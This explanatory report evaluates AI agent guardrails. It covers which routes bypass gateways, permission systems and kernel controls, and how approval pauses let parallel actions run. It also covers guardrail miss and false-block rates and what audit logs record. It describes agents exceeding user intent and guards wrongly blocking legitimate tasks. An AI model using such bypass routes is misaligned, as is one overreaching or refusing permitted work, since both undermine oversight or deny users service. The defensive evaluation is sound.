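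Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to produce such a report. It first predicts a control's coverage from its source code, then measures it on a running agent.

### Fifteen routes to an effect

The researchers and two AI models each drafted a list of the routes that real harnesses offer, reviewed one another's drafts and settled on 15. Six involve tool servers, programs that provide tools to a harness, often over MCP. Four involve code on the harness's own machine, and two involve network connections that are not tool calls. In another two, the agent hands work to a second agent or to a scheduler. In the last, the harness acts on the model's ordinary text without a tool call, as some coding assistants do when they turn an answer into file changes.

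An action counts as checked if it passes through the control, and as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a firewall, blocks it. It counts as bypassed if nothing checks or blocks it.

The table gives the outcomes Toyoda and colleagues derived for three placements. The first is a plain gateway in front of tool servers on the web. The second is the harness's permission system, which approves or refuses tool calls. The third is the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls every other program's access to files and the network. "Depends" means the outcome varies with how the company has connected the parts.

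| Route | Gateway | Permission system | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a tool server over the web | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a tool server on the same machine, through a pipe | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| The same call through another local channel | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| Tool that calls a tool server itself | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Other request to a tool server, such as fetching a document | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
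| Request from a tool server back to the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| File or network operation by a tool's code inside the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Program or shell command that the harness starts | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| Program that keeps running after its tool call ends | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
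| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Connection through a local go-between program | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Work handed to another agent | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Job handed to a scheduler | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
| Action taken from the model's text without a tool call | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has built-in file tools that guardscope gives as an example of file operations by a tool's own code. Anthropic states that these tools follow permission rules, so the permission system does check the agent's request to edit a file. "Bypassed" therefore makes sense only for the operation that the tool then carries out.

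### Eight places to put a control

Guardscope compares eight arrangements, which differ in the information they give a check as well as in the routes they cover:

| Placement | Routes covered | What the check receives |
|---|---|---|
| No control | None | Nothing |
| Gateway for web tool servers | 1 checked | Content of the tool calls that pass through |
| The same, with other outbound connections blocked | 1 checked, 1 prevented | The same |
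| The same, with local tool servers also routed through it | 3 checked, 1 prevented | The same |
| Harness's permission system | 5 checked | Tool name, input values and session context |
| Permission system plus gateway | 5 checked | Both of the above |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 checked | Input values only |
| Kernel | 13 checked | File paths, network addresses and process history |

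Adding a plain gateway to the permission system leaves the total at five, because the permission system already checks the gateway's one route. The gateway does provide more information about calls on that route and a second chance to stop them.

Controls placed above the kernel, such as gateways and harness checks, miss five routes even when combined: operations by a tool's own code, go-between programs, programs that outlive their tool call, scheduled jobs, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. A control in the kernel covers four of them. It catches a scheduled job only if the job triggers a monitored event when it runs.

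Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining placements above the kernel adds information but not coverage. This is true of the combination in their table but slightly too strong as a general claim, because their own results imply that a permission system together with blocked outbound connections would deal with six routes.

Most of the products they classified cover a narrow range of an agent's actions. Gateways are the largest group, and the only policy control they classified as running in the kernel is ActPlane, a research system.

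### Replaying 15 actions

To test these predictions, the researchers ran all eight arrangements with a harness called Pi. They replayed a fixed set of 15 actions without a language model so that the attempted actions were the same in every run.

Before each run, guardscope sends an action that the policy must deny. The run goes ahead only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal, because a control that was still starting would look as if the agent had bypassed it. During the run, a separate sensor records what happens in the kernel, and guardscope compares this record with the control's log. If the kernel record shows an effect and the log has no matching decision, the action bypassed the control. Guardscope counts a denial only if the kernel record shows that the action had no effect.

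The gateway used Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source policy layer. On its own, it checked only calls to web tool servers. Blocking other outbound connections also prevented the two direct network connections in the set.

Together, the permission system and gateway checked all seven tool calls in the set. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs, using credentials and connecting directly to the network, took effect unchecked. The paper counts the program launches in this test as operations by a tool's own code, unlike the launches in the first table, which the harness starts and the permission system checks. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary request to run a shell command would escape the checks.

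ActPlane, which works in the kernel, also checked seven of the 15. It allowed six and killed one program as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message of a type it doesn't monitor. A kernel control could in principle check tool calls too, as the 13 routes in the table imply, but only if its developers set it to monitor the right events.

The permission system and ActPlane therefore covered almost opposite halves of the set. Toyoda and colleagues didn't run the combination, but the two lists imply it would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

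These counts aren't failure rates, because the researchers chose the mix of actions, and a real agent might make a thousand tool calls for each direct connection. The 15 actions use only four of the 15 routes, so the results for the other 11 come only from analysis. The control may also have made the wrong decision about an action counted as "checked".

The choice of harness also limits the results. Pi and OpenClaw, which the researchers tested only with the plain gateway, run on machines whose owners can install a kernel sensor. A company using Salesforce's Agentforce can't install one beneath its agent, and guardscope's results can't show which routes exist inside such a platform.

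### How a kernel-level check works

ActPlane loads small programs into the Linux kernel. They run whenever a process opens a file, starts another program or connects to the network. ActPlane also attaches labels to data sources. If a process reads a protected customer file, the process receives the file's label, and so does any program it starts or file it writes. A rule can then stop any process with that label from connecting to an outside address, even if the connection comes from a script that runs three steps later.

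*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested its system on 38 rules from software projects, such as running the tests before saving a change to the shared code. For each rule, a language model produced two sequences of actions that obeyed it and three that broke it. One broke the rule through a direct tool call, one through a script, and one through a supporting file that a harmless-looking command ran.

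ActPlane detected 77 per cent of the 114 violations, while three checks on tool calls detected between 34 and 40 per cent. The tool-call checks detected almost none of the violations hidden in supporting files. The gap is this large partly because two of the test's three kinds of violation were indirect, so an agent that rarely runs scripts would gain less from ActPlane.

ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 harmless sequences. In 17 of those cases, the language model that translated the rules into ActPlane's format had made them too broad. Other rules were too narrow and caused misses. After one round of corrections, the detection rate rose to 95 per cent. Kernel coverage solves the problem of hidden routes, but it still depends on rules that describe the forbidden action correctly.

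Explanations mattered even more for ActPlane than for LEANGUARD. A kernel normally refuses an operation with only an error code. Agents that received a generic denial went on to comply in 31 per cent of detected cases, compared with 98 per cent when ActPlane told them which rule they had broken and how to follow it.

Speed is less of an obstacle. ActPlane added 1.9 per cent to the running time of a typical agent workload and at most 8.4 per cent to that of a demanding software build. Installation may be harder, since Toyoda and colleagues could load ActPlane on only one of the three Linux kernel versions they tried.

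### What each placement can tell about a refund

Suppose the lamp shop's agent requests a €600 refund for the €60 lamp. The gateway receives the order number and the amount, so a rule there can block the call. The permission system also has the conversation, in which the customer asked for €60. The kernel's records show that a process connected to the tool server and sent data, but they would show the same for a correct refund.

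*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controls on agents, concludes that a kernel control can enforce fixed bans on files and addresses but can't determine whether an action matches the user's request. It recommends kernel checks as a backstop for controls that have the context to do so.

In the ActPlane paper, Zheng and colleagues classified 1,361 rules that 64 software projects had written for their coding agents. The kernel could enforce 45 per cent of them. It couldn't enforce the 38 per cent that required reading the contents of files, or the 17 per cent that concerned the agent's reasoning or style. It could probably enforce a smaller share of a shop's refund policy, because refund rules mostly concern amounts, dates and reasons.

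A plain gateway may suit the lamp shop better than its coverage of one route in 15 suggests. If the agent can act only through its four tools, and all four run on a web tool server, that route is the only one the agent has and the gateway's placement coverage is 100 per cent. This changes if the shop adds a tool that runs code, perhaps to total a customer's past orders, because the agent can then start programs that can open their own connections.

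The shop can close the most dangerous of the new routes without a refund-specific check. The agent's machine never needs to contact the payment company, because the tool server does that. A firewall or kernel rule can therefore block the payment company's address on the agent's machine, and every legitimate refund will still go through the gateway.

The shop could also enforce the check at the system that carries out the action. *Faramesh* allows a tool to require proof that a check has approved the action. If the payment system rejects any refund without that proof, an agent can't avoid the check by sending the request another way. This suits refunds because they all end at one system. Customers' addresses are harder to protect this way, since an agent could send them out by email, in a file upload or in a web search.

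### Forced routing in products

Forced routing means blocking or redirecting an agent's other connections. On Microsoft's platforms, a company has to set it up, and it covers only part of the traffic.

Microsoft says that, by default, agents in Copilot Studio connect to outside services without passing through any network security controls. A preview feature can send their traffic through Microsoft's filtering service, which blocks dangerous sites and controls file transfers. As of June 2026, the feature covers only some ready-made connectors and leaves out Bing searches, according to Microsoft's *Configure Global Secure Access, the Secure Web and AI Gateway for agents*. Custom connectors that existed before a company turned the feature on also bypass the service until someone updates them.

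In Foundry, a company can route tools through a gateway that limits how often agents can use them and from where. Microsoft's *Govern MCP tools by using an AI gateway (preview)* explains that Foundry sets the route when someone creates the tool. Tools created before the gateway keep calling their servers directly until an administrator recreates them. The administrator can confirm the change by checking that the tool's address is now the gateway's.

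The Foundry gateway accepts only MCP tools, but in April 2026 Microsoft's list of tools that support guardrail scanning did not include them. The list did include SharePoint search and tools built on OpenAPI, a standard for describing web services. An agent that uses MCP tools and tools from the list could therefore have a gateway and a guardrail but no tool covered by both.

Even an operating-system boundary may cover only some of an agent's tools. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files and sites its shell commands can reach, but Anthropic notes that the built-in file tools and local tool servers run outside it. The University of Vermont warns its users that shell commands and file tools are two paths to the same files, so a control on one doesn't necessarily cover the other. If the shop blocked a folder of customer records only in the sandbox, the agent could still open the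 records with the file-reading tool. The sandbox is also off by default, and if it can't start, commands run without it unless the company changes a setting.

Traffic can pass through a control without any rule applying to it. In the Copilot Studio feature, Microsoft says, agent traffic goes unfiltered until an administrator links the filtering policies to one particular security profile. If a developer installs the Agent Governance Toolkit but forgets to load any policies, it allows every action while its dashboard still shows the agent as "governed", according to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*. Guardscope requires the control to refuse a trial action before the test begins, which would expose both mistakes. A company can run the same check by attempting one harmless but forbidden action on each route.

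### Actions that continue during an approval pause

Even a control that covers the right tool can let other actions run when they should wait. Khan (2026) tested the approval step in six popular software packages for building agents in *Stop Means Stop*. Five of them, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause held only its own branch of the work, and another action in the same step ran while the person was still deciding.

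Suppose the model generates two tool calls in the same step, one to issue a €250 refund and one to email the customer that the money is on its way. The refund waits for approval, but the email goes out. If the reviewer then rejects the refund, the customer already has a written promise from the shop.

Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through one of the packages, LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 694 actions in later steps did. The reviewer can't prevent this by deciding faster, because the other action finishes before the request reaches anyone.

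How often this happens depends on how often the model requests several actions at once. On tasks designed to encourage this, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, combined an action that needed approval with another call in 14 per cent of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 per cent. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the gap didn't appear. A shop can't rely on this, since a new model may work differently and Khan could reliably trigger the gap with planted instructions. A safer design would have the harness run state-changing actions one at a time.

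Khan's fix, SoundGate, runs outside the agent software and holds every action in the run until the person decides. It blocked every violation in his tests, but this depends on every action with an effect going through it. Khan uses the kernel to force network traffic through SoundGate. This does not cover shared files or direct communication between programs on the same machine, which need separate restrictions.

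## How often do guardrails miss or block wrongly when tested?

Testers run a check on cases with known answers to measure how often it decides correctly on the actions that reach it.

### How a test is built

Testers label each case as harmful or harmless, run the guardrail at a fixed threshold and count its errors. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases the guardrail allows, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks. Suppose the lamp shop tests its refund check on 100 refunds it should refuse and 400 it should pay. If the check allows 10 of the 100 and blocks 8 of the 400, its miss rate is 10 per cent and its false-block rate is 2 per cent.

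How often a guardrail misses or wrongly blocks prompts depends on the threshold for treating them as harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested the open guard model Qwen3Guard, which has a middle grade called "controversial". The model caught 94.9 per cent of harmful prompts when that grade counted as harmful, and 82.3 per cent when it did not.

Testers also have to choose whether to score single tool calls or whole conversations. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 2 per cent of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 8 per cent of refunds that take four calls and 26 per cent of tasks that take fifteen. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested their guard on recorded sequences of about 15 calls each and counted a harmless sequence as blocked if it triggered even one false alarm. The guard blocked 12 of 18 harmless sequences,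 though 18 is too few for a reliable rate.

### Commercial filters on the same 1,400 prompts

BELLS-O compares 33 systems from 17 developers. None of its authors sells guardrails, and the UK AI Security Institute supported the work with a grant. This independence matters because, as Waibl and colleagues point out, a guardrail vendor published an earlier index in which its own products top most categories.

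To test checks on user input, they used 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. These are some of the results:

| System | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Lakera Guard | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 25.9% | 2.3% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 4 | 29.6% | 2.0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 47.1% | 1.7% |
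| Google's ShieldGemma 2B | 81.7% | 0.0% |

Waibl and colleagues ran Azure once and the others five times, and they call the Azure figures indicative. Azure's four harm categories also leave out several of the test's 11, such as cyberattacks and privacy, which probably explains part of its miss rate.

The lamp shop would probably see higher false-block rates than these. The testers used only clearly harmless prompts and left out borderline ones, so the set contains nothing like a furious email about a cracked lamp. Qwen3Guard blocked none of the 300 prompts, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its false-block rate still reaches 1.3 per cent.

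Lakera Guard did much worse on harmless requests written in the styles attackers use, flagging 82 per cent of them. Every specialised detector in that part of the test flagged more than a quarter. Waibl and colleagues attribute this to the detectors reacting more to a message's form than to its intent. Detectors did better on prompt injection, where a small open model called PIGuard missed 8 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of harmless messages.

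A good result on one test may not carry over to another. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three open guard models on 13 public datasets. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 46 per cent of harmful cases on average and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of harmless ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 49 per cent, though it had missed only 11 per cent in BELLS-O. Only two of the 13 datasets consist of plainly harmful requests, and several contain indirect prompt injection, which is a different task. The three researchers work at Microsoft, which sells a competing filter, but they set out to predict guardrail errors, not to rank products.

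### Guards that check tool calls

Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, tested checks on 300 agent actions, mostly shell commands, file operations and network requests. Yang wrote the guard, the test cases and the labels, and offers commercial licences for the guard. The comparison is still useful for showing how different kinds of check fail:

| Check | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions flagged | Median time |
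|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple text patterns | 88.4% | 0.0% | 0.05 ms |
| AgentTrust's rules | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.7 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3, a language model, as judge | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1.3 s |
| AgentTrust's rules plus that judge | 0.8% | 9.0% | 1.5 s |
| NeMo Guardrails, using DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 96.2% | 3.6 s |

Adding the judge to the rules cut misses to about a seventh but nearly quadrupled false alarms. Yang recommends using both where a missed action would be very harmful, and using the rules alone where people would resent frequent interruptions.

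NeMo's 96 per cent false-block rate in Yang's test isn't a reliable guide to the product's normal rate. The same DeepSeek model flagged only 7.5 per cent of safe actions when asked directly with a different prompt, so much of the difference may well come from how Yang set NeMo up. Yang denies that tuning explains the result and blames a design meant for chatbots.

On a larger set of 630 actions, the rules missed 6.4 per cent and flagged 2.1 per cent of safe ones. Yang reports adding rules for some of the cases the guard first missed and then keeping those cases in the test, so the figures don't show how the guard would handle new cases.

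Shang and colleagues tested something closer to a refund policy. They work at AWS AI Labs, part of a company that sells guardrails, and the guard they tested is their own. Their rules include limits on amounts, time windows, access only to one's own records and approval by two people. Every harmful case uses a permitted tool in a forbidden way, so a list of allowed tools would catch none of them. The main test has 1,070 episodes, half of them harmful:

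| Who applies the policy | Harmful episodes missed | Harmless episodes blocked or refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself, with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna as a separate guard | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| A small model trained as a guard | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The guard was trained on the same ten kinds of rule, though in different simulated businesses. It missed about 19 per cent on the outside sequences mentioned earlier.

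Before that training, the same small model flagged 97 per cent of the calls that broke a rule, but harmful calls still ran in 20 per cent of harmful episodes. The model often marked calls for verification when it should have blocked them, and in the test only a block stopped a call. A company whose harness holds such calls for a person to review would get better protection from the same verdicts.

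Few tests use real traffic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the actions of the company's coding agent. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless calls in a set of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out.

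The false-block rate is low because calls are checked in two stages. A fast first stage wrongly flags 8.5 per cent of harmless calls, and a slower second stage rechecks only the calls that the first stage flagged. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions, which raises the share of the 52 dangerous actions that are missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

The 17 per cent figure is only a rough estimate because it comes from 52 cases. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. The set is small because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A classifier could make the same error when a manager types "refund everyone who complained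 about the lamps".

Guards can also block too much. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that many guard models flag harmless tool calls once planted instructions appear anywhere earlier in the conversation. If a customer's attachment contained such instructions and the shop's agent ignored them, the guard might still block her correct refund.

### When the final action looks harmless

Some harmful actions look exactly like harmless ones. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 pairs of office tasks in which both tasks end in the same action. In one pair, an agent submits a review form to a marketing partner, and the final call is "submit form" in both tasks. The harmless form contains only summary statistics, while the harmful one combines customers' identities with what they bought.

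A language model caught 9 per cent of the violations when it received only the final action, and 96 per cent when it could use the earlier steps and the business records to work out the situation. With that added context, it wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the violations' harmless counterparts. The 9 per cent is not an estimate of the share of real violations such a check would catch, because the researchers chose cases in which the final action alone doesn't reveal the violation.

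Keyword filters and rules on single steps missed every case. A rule-based guard that read all the earlier steps still missed 92 per cent of cases, because it didn't infer facts such as whether anyone had approved the action. GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason about the earlier steps, missed 39 per cent.

Most of the researchers work at universities, mainly RMIT in Melbourne, and one works at a company called YepAI.

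### Legitimate tasks that guards prevent

False-block rates don't measure whether the agent recovers from a block and finishes the job, so testers check this by comparing how many tasks it completes with and without the guard, as the LEANGUARD study did.

Kang, Yu and Hwang ran such a comparison in *PolicyGuard*, which shares its name with the check on coding prompts but is a different system. Their guard is a language model that reads the whole conversation before each call that would change something. They compared it with ToolGuard, which uses program code to check only the values in the call. The agents handled 50 airline customer-service tasks four times each, and a task counted only if the agent got it right all four times:

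| Agent's model | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard made Sonnet's service worse overall, even though it slightly improved refusals. In the 24 airline tasks where the agent should refuse the customer, the number it consistently got right rose from 23 to 24. In the other 26, where it should make a change such as a booking, that number fell from 13 to 5.

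The researchers were testing their own guard against a rival, and they used only 50 tasks, so several of the differences for single models could be due to chance. Their most convincing result comes from a version of the guard that couldn't read the conversation. It blocked legitimate changes in all 104 runs that required one, because it couldn't tell whether the customer had agreed.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of error in one score. It pairs each forbidden request at a simulated retailer with a similar permitted one. In one pair, a customer wants a refund issued as a new gift card, sent to an outside email address without the required approval, and another wants the refund put on a gift card already in his account. An agent earns credit for refusing the forbidden request only to the extent that it completes the permitted one, so an agent that refuses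 every request scores zero. The university researchers tested two guards, which did not consistently improve this score.

### Ten harmful calls among 10,000

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of harmful cases than real traffic does, so a guardrail's blocks are more often correct in tests than they will be in use.

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a guardrail misses 10 per cent of harmful calls and blocks 2 per cent of harmless ones. It blocks nine harmful calls, lets one through, and also blocks about 200 of the 9,990 harmless calls. Only nine of the roughly 209 blocked calls, or about 4 per cent, are harmful.

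On a test set with 500 harmful and 500 harmless calls, the same guardrail would make 450 correct blocks and 10 false ones, so 98 per cent of its blocks would be right. Its error rates are the same, so the difference comes only from the mix of calls.

Lowering the false-block rate helps much more than catching the last harmful call:

| Harmless calls blocked | False blocks a day | Share of blocks that are right |
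|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 4% |
| 0.4% | 40 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% |

If the guardrail caught all 10 harmful calls but still blocked 2 per cent of harmless ones, just under 5 per cent of the calls it blocked would be harmful.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because the guardrail classifies about 98 per cent of calls correctly, while one that allowed every call would be correct on 99.9 per cent.

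Whether 200 false blocks a day are acceptable depends on how much work each block causes and what harm the blocks prevent. When Anthropic's coding agent is wrongly blocked, it usually has to retry only once. If a person at the shop spends two minutes on each block, 209 blocks take about seven hours a day. That is too much time to spend stopping nine harmful calls if they are €60 refunds, but it is probably worthwhile if they would send customers' records to strangers.

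### How long the checks take

The guard models in BELLS-O were faster than general-purpose models doing the same job, about five times faster on content moderation. Qwen3Guard averaged 0.19 seconds per prompt, Lakera Guard 0.21 and OpenAI's moderation service 0.34, compared with 1.04 for GPT-5.2 and 1.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Qwen3Guard figure leaves out network time because the researchers ran that model on their own machine.

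When a guardrail checks an agent's actions, its slowest answers can matter more than its average speed. The check by Cong and colleagues that reconstructs the situation took 0.43 seconds for a typical action, but 5 per cent of actions took 1.9 seconds or longer. Copilot Studio allows a check one second to answer and by default lets the action go ahead after that, so those slow actions would go unchecked if it used this check. A buyer should therefore ask for the time within which 95 or 99 per cent of answers arrive.

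A company can also save time by checking fewer calls. PolicyGuard skips calls that only read data. In the lamp refund, it would check the payment and the email but not the two lookups.

### What the test sets leave out

**A company's own rules**, such as the lamp shop's thirty-day limit, are the largest omission from public tests, which can't include them. General filters do badly on rules outside their categories. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested filters on cases based on the EU's AI Act. It reports F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Azure Content Safety averaged 0.002 and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail 0.283. Azure's filter covers only four categories of harm, so its low score mainly shows that the test cases fell outside them.

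Tests also rarely include long sequences of actions. BELLS-O doesn't cover agents or multi-turn conversations, and every violation in the AWS test can be detected from a single call. A guard could do well on both tests and still miss the marketing form.

The tests also cover few languages. For its test of disguised requests, BELLS-O translated some prompts into languages that models handle poorly and deliberately left out widely used languages. The results are therefore little help in predicting how a filter would treat an ordinary complaint in Polish.

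Guardrail test results also go out of date when a company changes the model behind its agent. The same ToolGuard code helped GPT 5.4 and hurt Sonnet 4.6, because the two models make different tool calls and recover differently from a block. The company should therefore retest after switching models, even if the guardrails haven't changed.

Some tests overstate how well a guardrail works because a related model wrote some of the test prompts. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model caught 97 per cent of harmful prompts, suspiciously more than the other systems. Another Mistral model had written some of those prompts. After the researchers had them paraphrased, the small model's score fell to 94 per cent, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

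Finally, attackers who adapt to a guardrail will raise its miss rate above the one measured on a fixed test.

### How a company can test its own guardrails

A company can directly estimate false blocks on its own traffic by running a guardrail in *simulation mode*, which only logs what the guardrail would have blocked. No public test can provide this estimate. In the example above, staff would review about 209 calls from one day and find that nine deserved a block.

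A simulation leaves out the misses and can't show how the agent would have reacted to a block. To measure lost tasks, the shop has to enforce the guardrail on a small share of its cases and compare how many the agent completes with and without it. Harmful calls still take effect during a simulation, so the shop should keep its existing controls on.

Cong and colleagues did something similar with four weeks of records from a real e-commerce marketing agent. Judged by final outcomes, 8 per cent of the workflows broke company policy. The researchers' measure of unresolved risk was higher, at 61 per cent, because it also counts actions that would break policy if carried out, such as sending an outside platform a draft that contains internal prices. They replayed the flagged actions in a sandbox to confirm that each would cause a violation. The check wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of harmless cases.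 Because it ran on old records, the audit doesn't show how the agent would have worked with the check in force.

*Planted test cases* measure how often guardrails miss. The shop sends its agent invented requests whose correct outcomes it already knows, using test accounts and a payment system that moves no money. One request might seek a refund for a lamp bought four months ago, another might use a different customer's order number, and a third might attach a document with a false price. The shop should pair each one with a similar harmless request, so that a guardrail can't pass by blocking everything.

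The result applies only to the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant, and small sets leave a lot of uncertainty. If the guardrail catches all of 60 planted cases, its true miss rate for such cases could still be about 5 per cent. Once developers have adjusted the guardrail to catch a particular case, that case no longer measures how it handles new ones, so the shop should keep some cases hidden from the developers. Anthropic did this with the help of Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. After Anthropic improved its classifier using one set of attacks, Apollo tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed.

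Companies can test their human reviewers the same way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's requests. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. Only the displayed text was dangerous, so approving it did no harm. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, and Anthropic's classifier caught 89 per cent. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

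Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Even so, a shop that holds large refunds for approval has good reason to test its staff with a few planted requests that they should reject.

*Sampled review of allowed traffic* can find harms that nobody thought to plant, but harmful calls are so rare that a random sample will usually contain none. In the example, the guardrail allows about 9,791 calls a day, one of them harmful, and a random sample of 500 has about a 5 per cent chance of including it. If reviewers find no harm in the sample, they can be fairly confident only that fewer than 0.6 per cent of allowed calls are harmful, which could still mean nearly 60 a day.

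The shop can do better by reviewing more of the calls that could do serious damage, such as refunds above €100 and emails with attachments, and fewer of the rest. To estimate the total number of misses, it then has to weight each group by its share of the traffic. The reviewers also need the order records, and sometimes later evidence such as a returned lamp.

Some companies can't let staff read customers' messages. Faulkner and colleagues tested whether a second model could estimate whether a guardrail's verdict was right without anyone reading the text. The weakest of their three guard models was right 58 per cent of the time, and the second model could distinguish its right verdicts from its wrong ones in 84 per cent of cases. The results varied widely between datasets, and the gains were small when the second model received only a scrambled version of the text. Such estimates can help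 a company decide which verdicts to distrust, but it would still need planted cases to check the estimates.

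## What do audit logs record, and what can be detected from them?

When staff review a sample of an agent's refunds, they rely on its audit log, so they can find only the mistakes they can reconstruct from it. If an entry reads only "refund, 10:14, success", they can tell that the agent paid a refund but can't judge whether it should have.

### One refund in the log

For the €60 lamp refund, a useful entry would look something like this:

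| What a reviewer needs | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Time and place in the run | 3 March, 10:14:07, run 5521, step 5 |
| Who asked | The customer, in email 8830 |
| Which agent | Refund agent, version 12, and the name of its model |
| What the agent had read | Order 1042 (lamp, €60, delivered 28 February) and the current refund policy |
| Tool and input values | Pay refund: order 1042, €60 |
| Guardrail verdict | Allowed by the refund-limit rule, version 3 |
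| Result | Paid, confirmation 77120 |

If the agent had paid €600, a reviewer could compare the input values with the order record. A recorded price of €60 would suggest that the agent made an error or relied on something else it had read, while €600 would suggest bad data in the shop's database. The version numbers let the reviewer judge the refund by the limit in force at the time, which the shop may have changed since.

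The verdict field needs a value for "no answer". In Copilot Studio, a tool call can go ahead because the outside security service didn't respond within its one-second limit, and a log that records only "allowed" or "blocked" wouldn't show that. The recorded result should come from the payment system, because the agent may tell a customer that her refund went through when it didn't.

The run number connects this entry to the other three tool calls and to whatever the email and payment systems recorded.

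Copying the customer's whole record into the log would create a second store of personal data to protect. Logging only a reference to order 1042 avoids this, but if someone later corrects the order, the reviewer will see something different from what the agent read. The shop can solve both problems by logging a version number with the reference, if its database keeps old versions.

### What Microsoft, Salesforce and AWS keep

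Microsoft's unified audit log collects records from across Microsoft 365. The log has an entry for each exchange with Copilot, which records the user, the time, the application, the model, and any agent involved, including the agent's version. The entry also lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed, with their sensitivity labels. For each item, it shows whether a policy blocked access and whether Microsoft detected planted instructions. Agents that a company builds in Copilot Studio produce the same kind of entry.

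The entry contains ID numbers for the prompt and the answer but not their text. *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, by Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, gives two reasons for leaving the text out. If the text were logged, administrators could read everyone's questions, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could collect them.

Microsoft stores the text of Copilot conversations separately from the audit log, in compliance records in the user's mailbox. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) examined these records. According to Microsoft, compliance managers can also open transcripts through another Purview tool. An investigator can therefore use the audit log to establish, for example, that Copilot opened a payroll file at 14:02, but needs the compliance records or transcripts to learn what the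 employee asked.

Thorough records can also cause legal trouble. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave about files that Copilot opens briefly while looking for an answer. If the log lists such a file, the other side in a lawsuit could demand the file as possibly relevant.

Microsoft's list of common fields includes the plugins that Copilot used, but not the input values passed to a tool. A log entry for the lamp refund might show that the agent used the refund tool, but the reviewer would have to get the amount from the payment system.

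Salesforce's audit trail does store the text, but only after the customer turns collection on. The data then appears within 24 hours. *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud* (Bhonsle, 2024) recommends using this data to continuously monitor how employees use generative AI. Salesforce warns that reports will show a gap for any period when collection was off, so an administrator who turns it off loses the records for that period but leaves a visible gap.

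AWS says its AgentCore gateway provides only metrics by default, such as the number of requests and how long they took. To get log entries as well, a company using it has to follow AWS's instructions and create a place to store them.

CloudTrail, Amazon's general record of activity in a cloud account, shows who sent a request to the gateway and when, according to AWS's *Logging Gateway API calls with CloudTrail*. But AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* says that AWS removes the contents of tool requests and responses from the log entries. CloudTrail could therefore show that the refund agent called the gateway at 10:14, but not whether it asked for €60 or €600.

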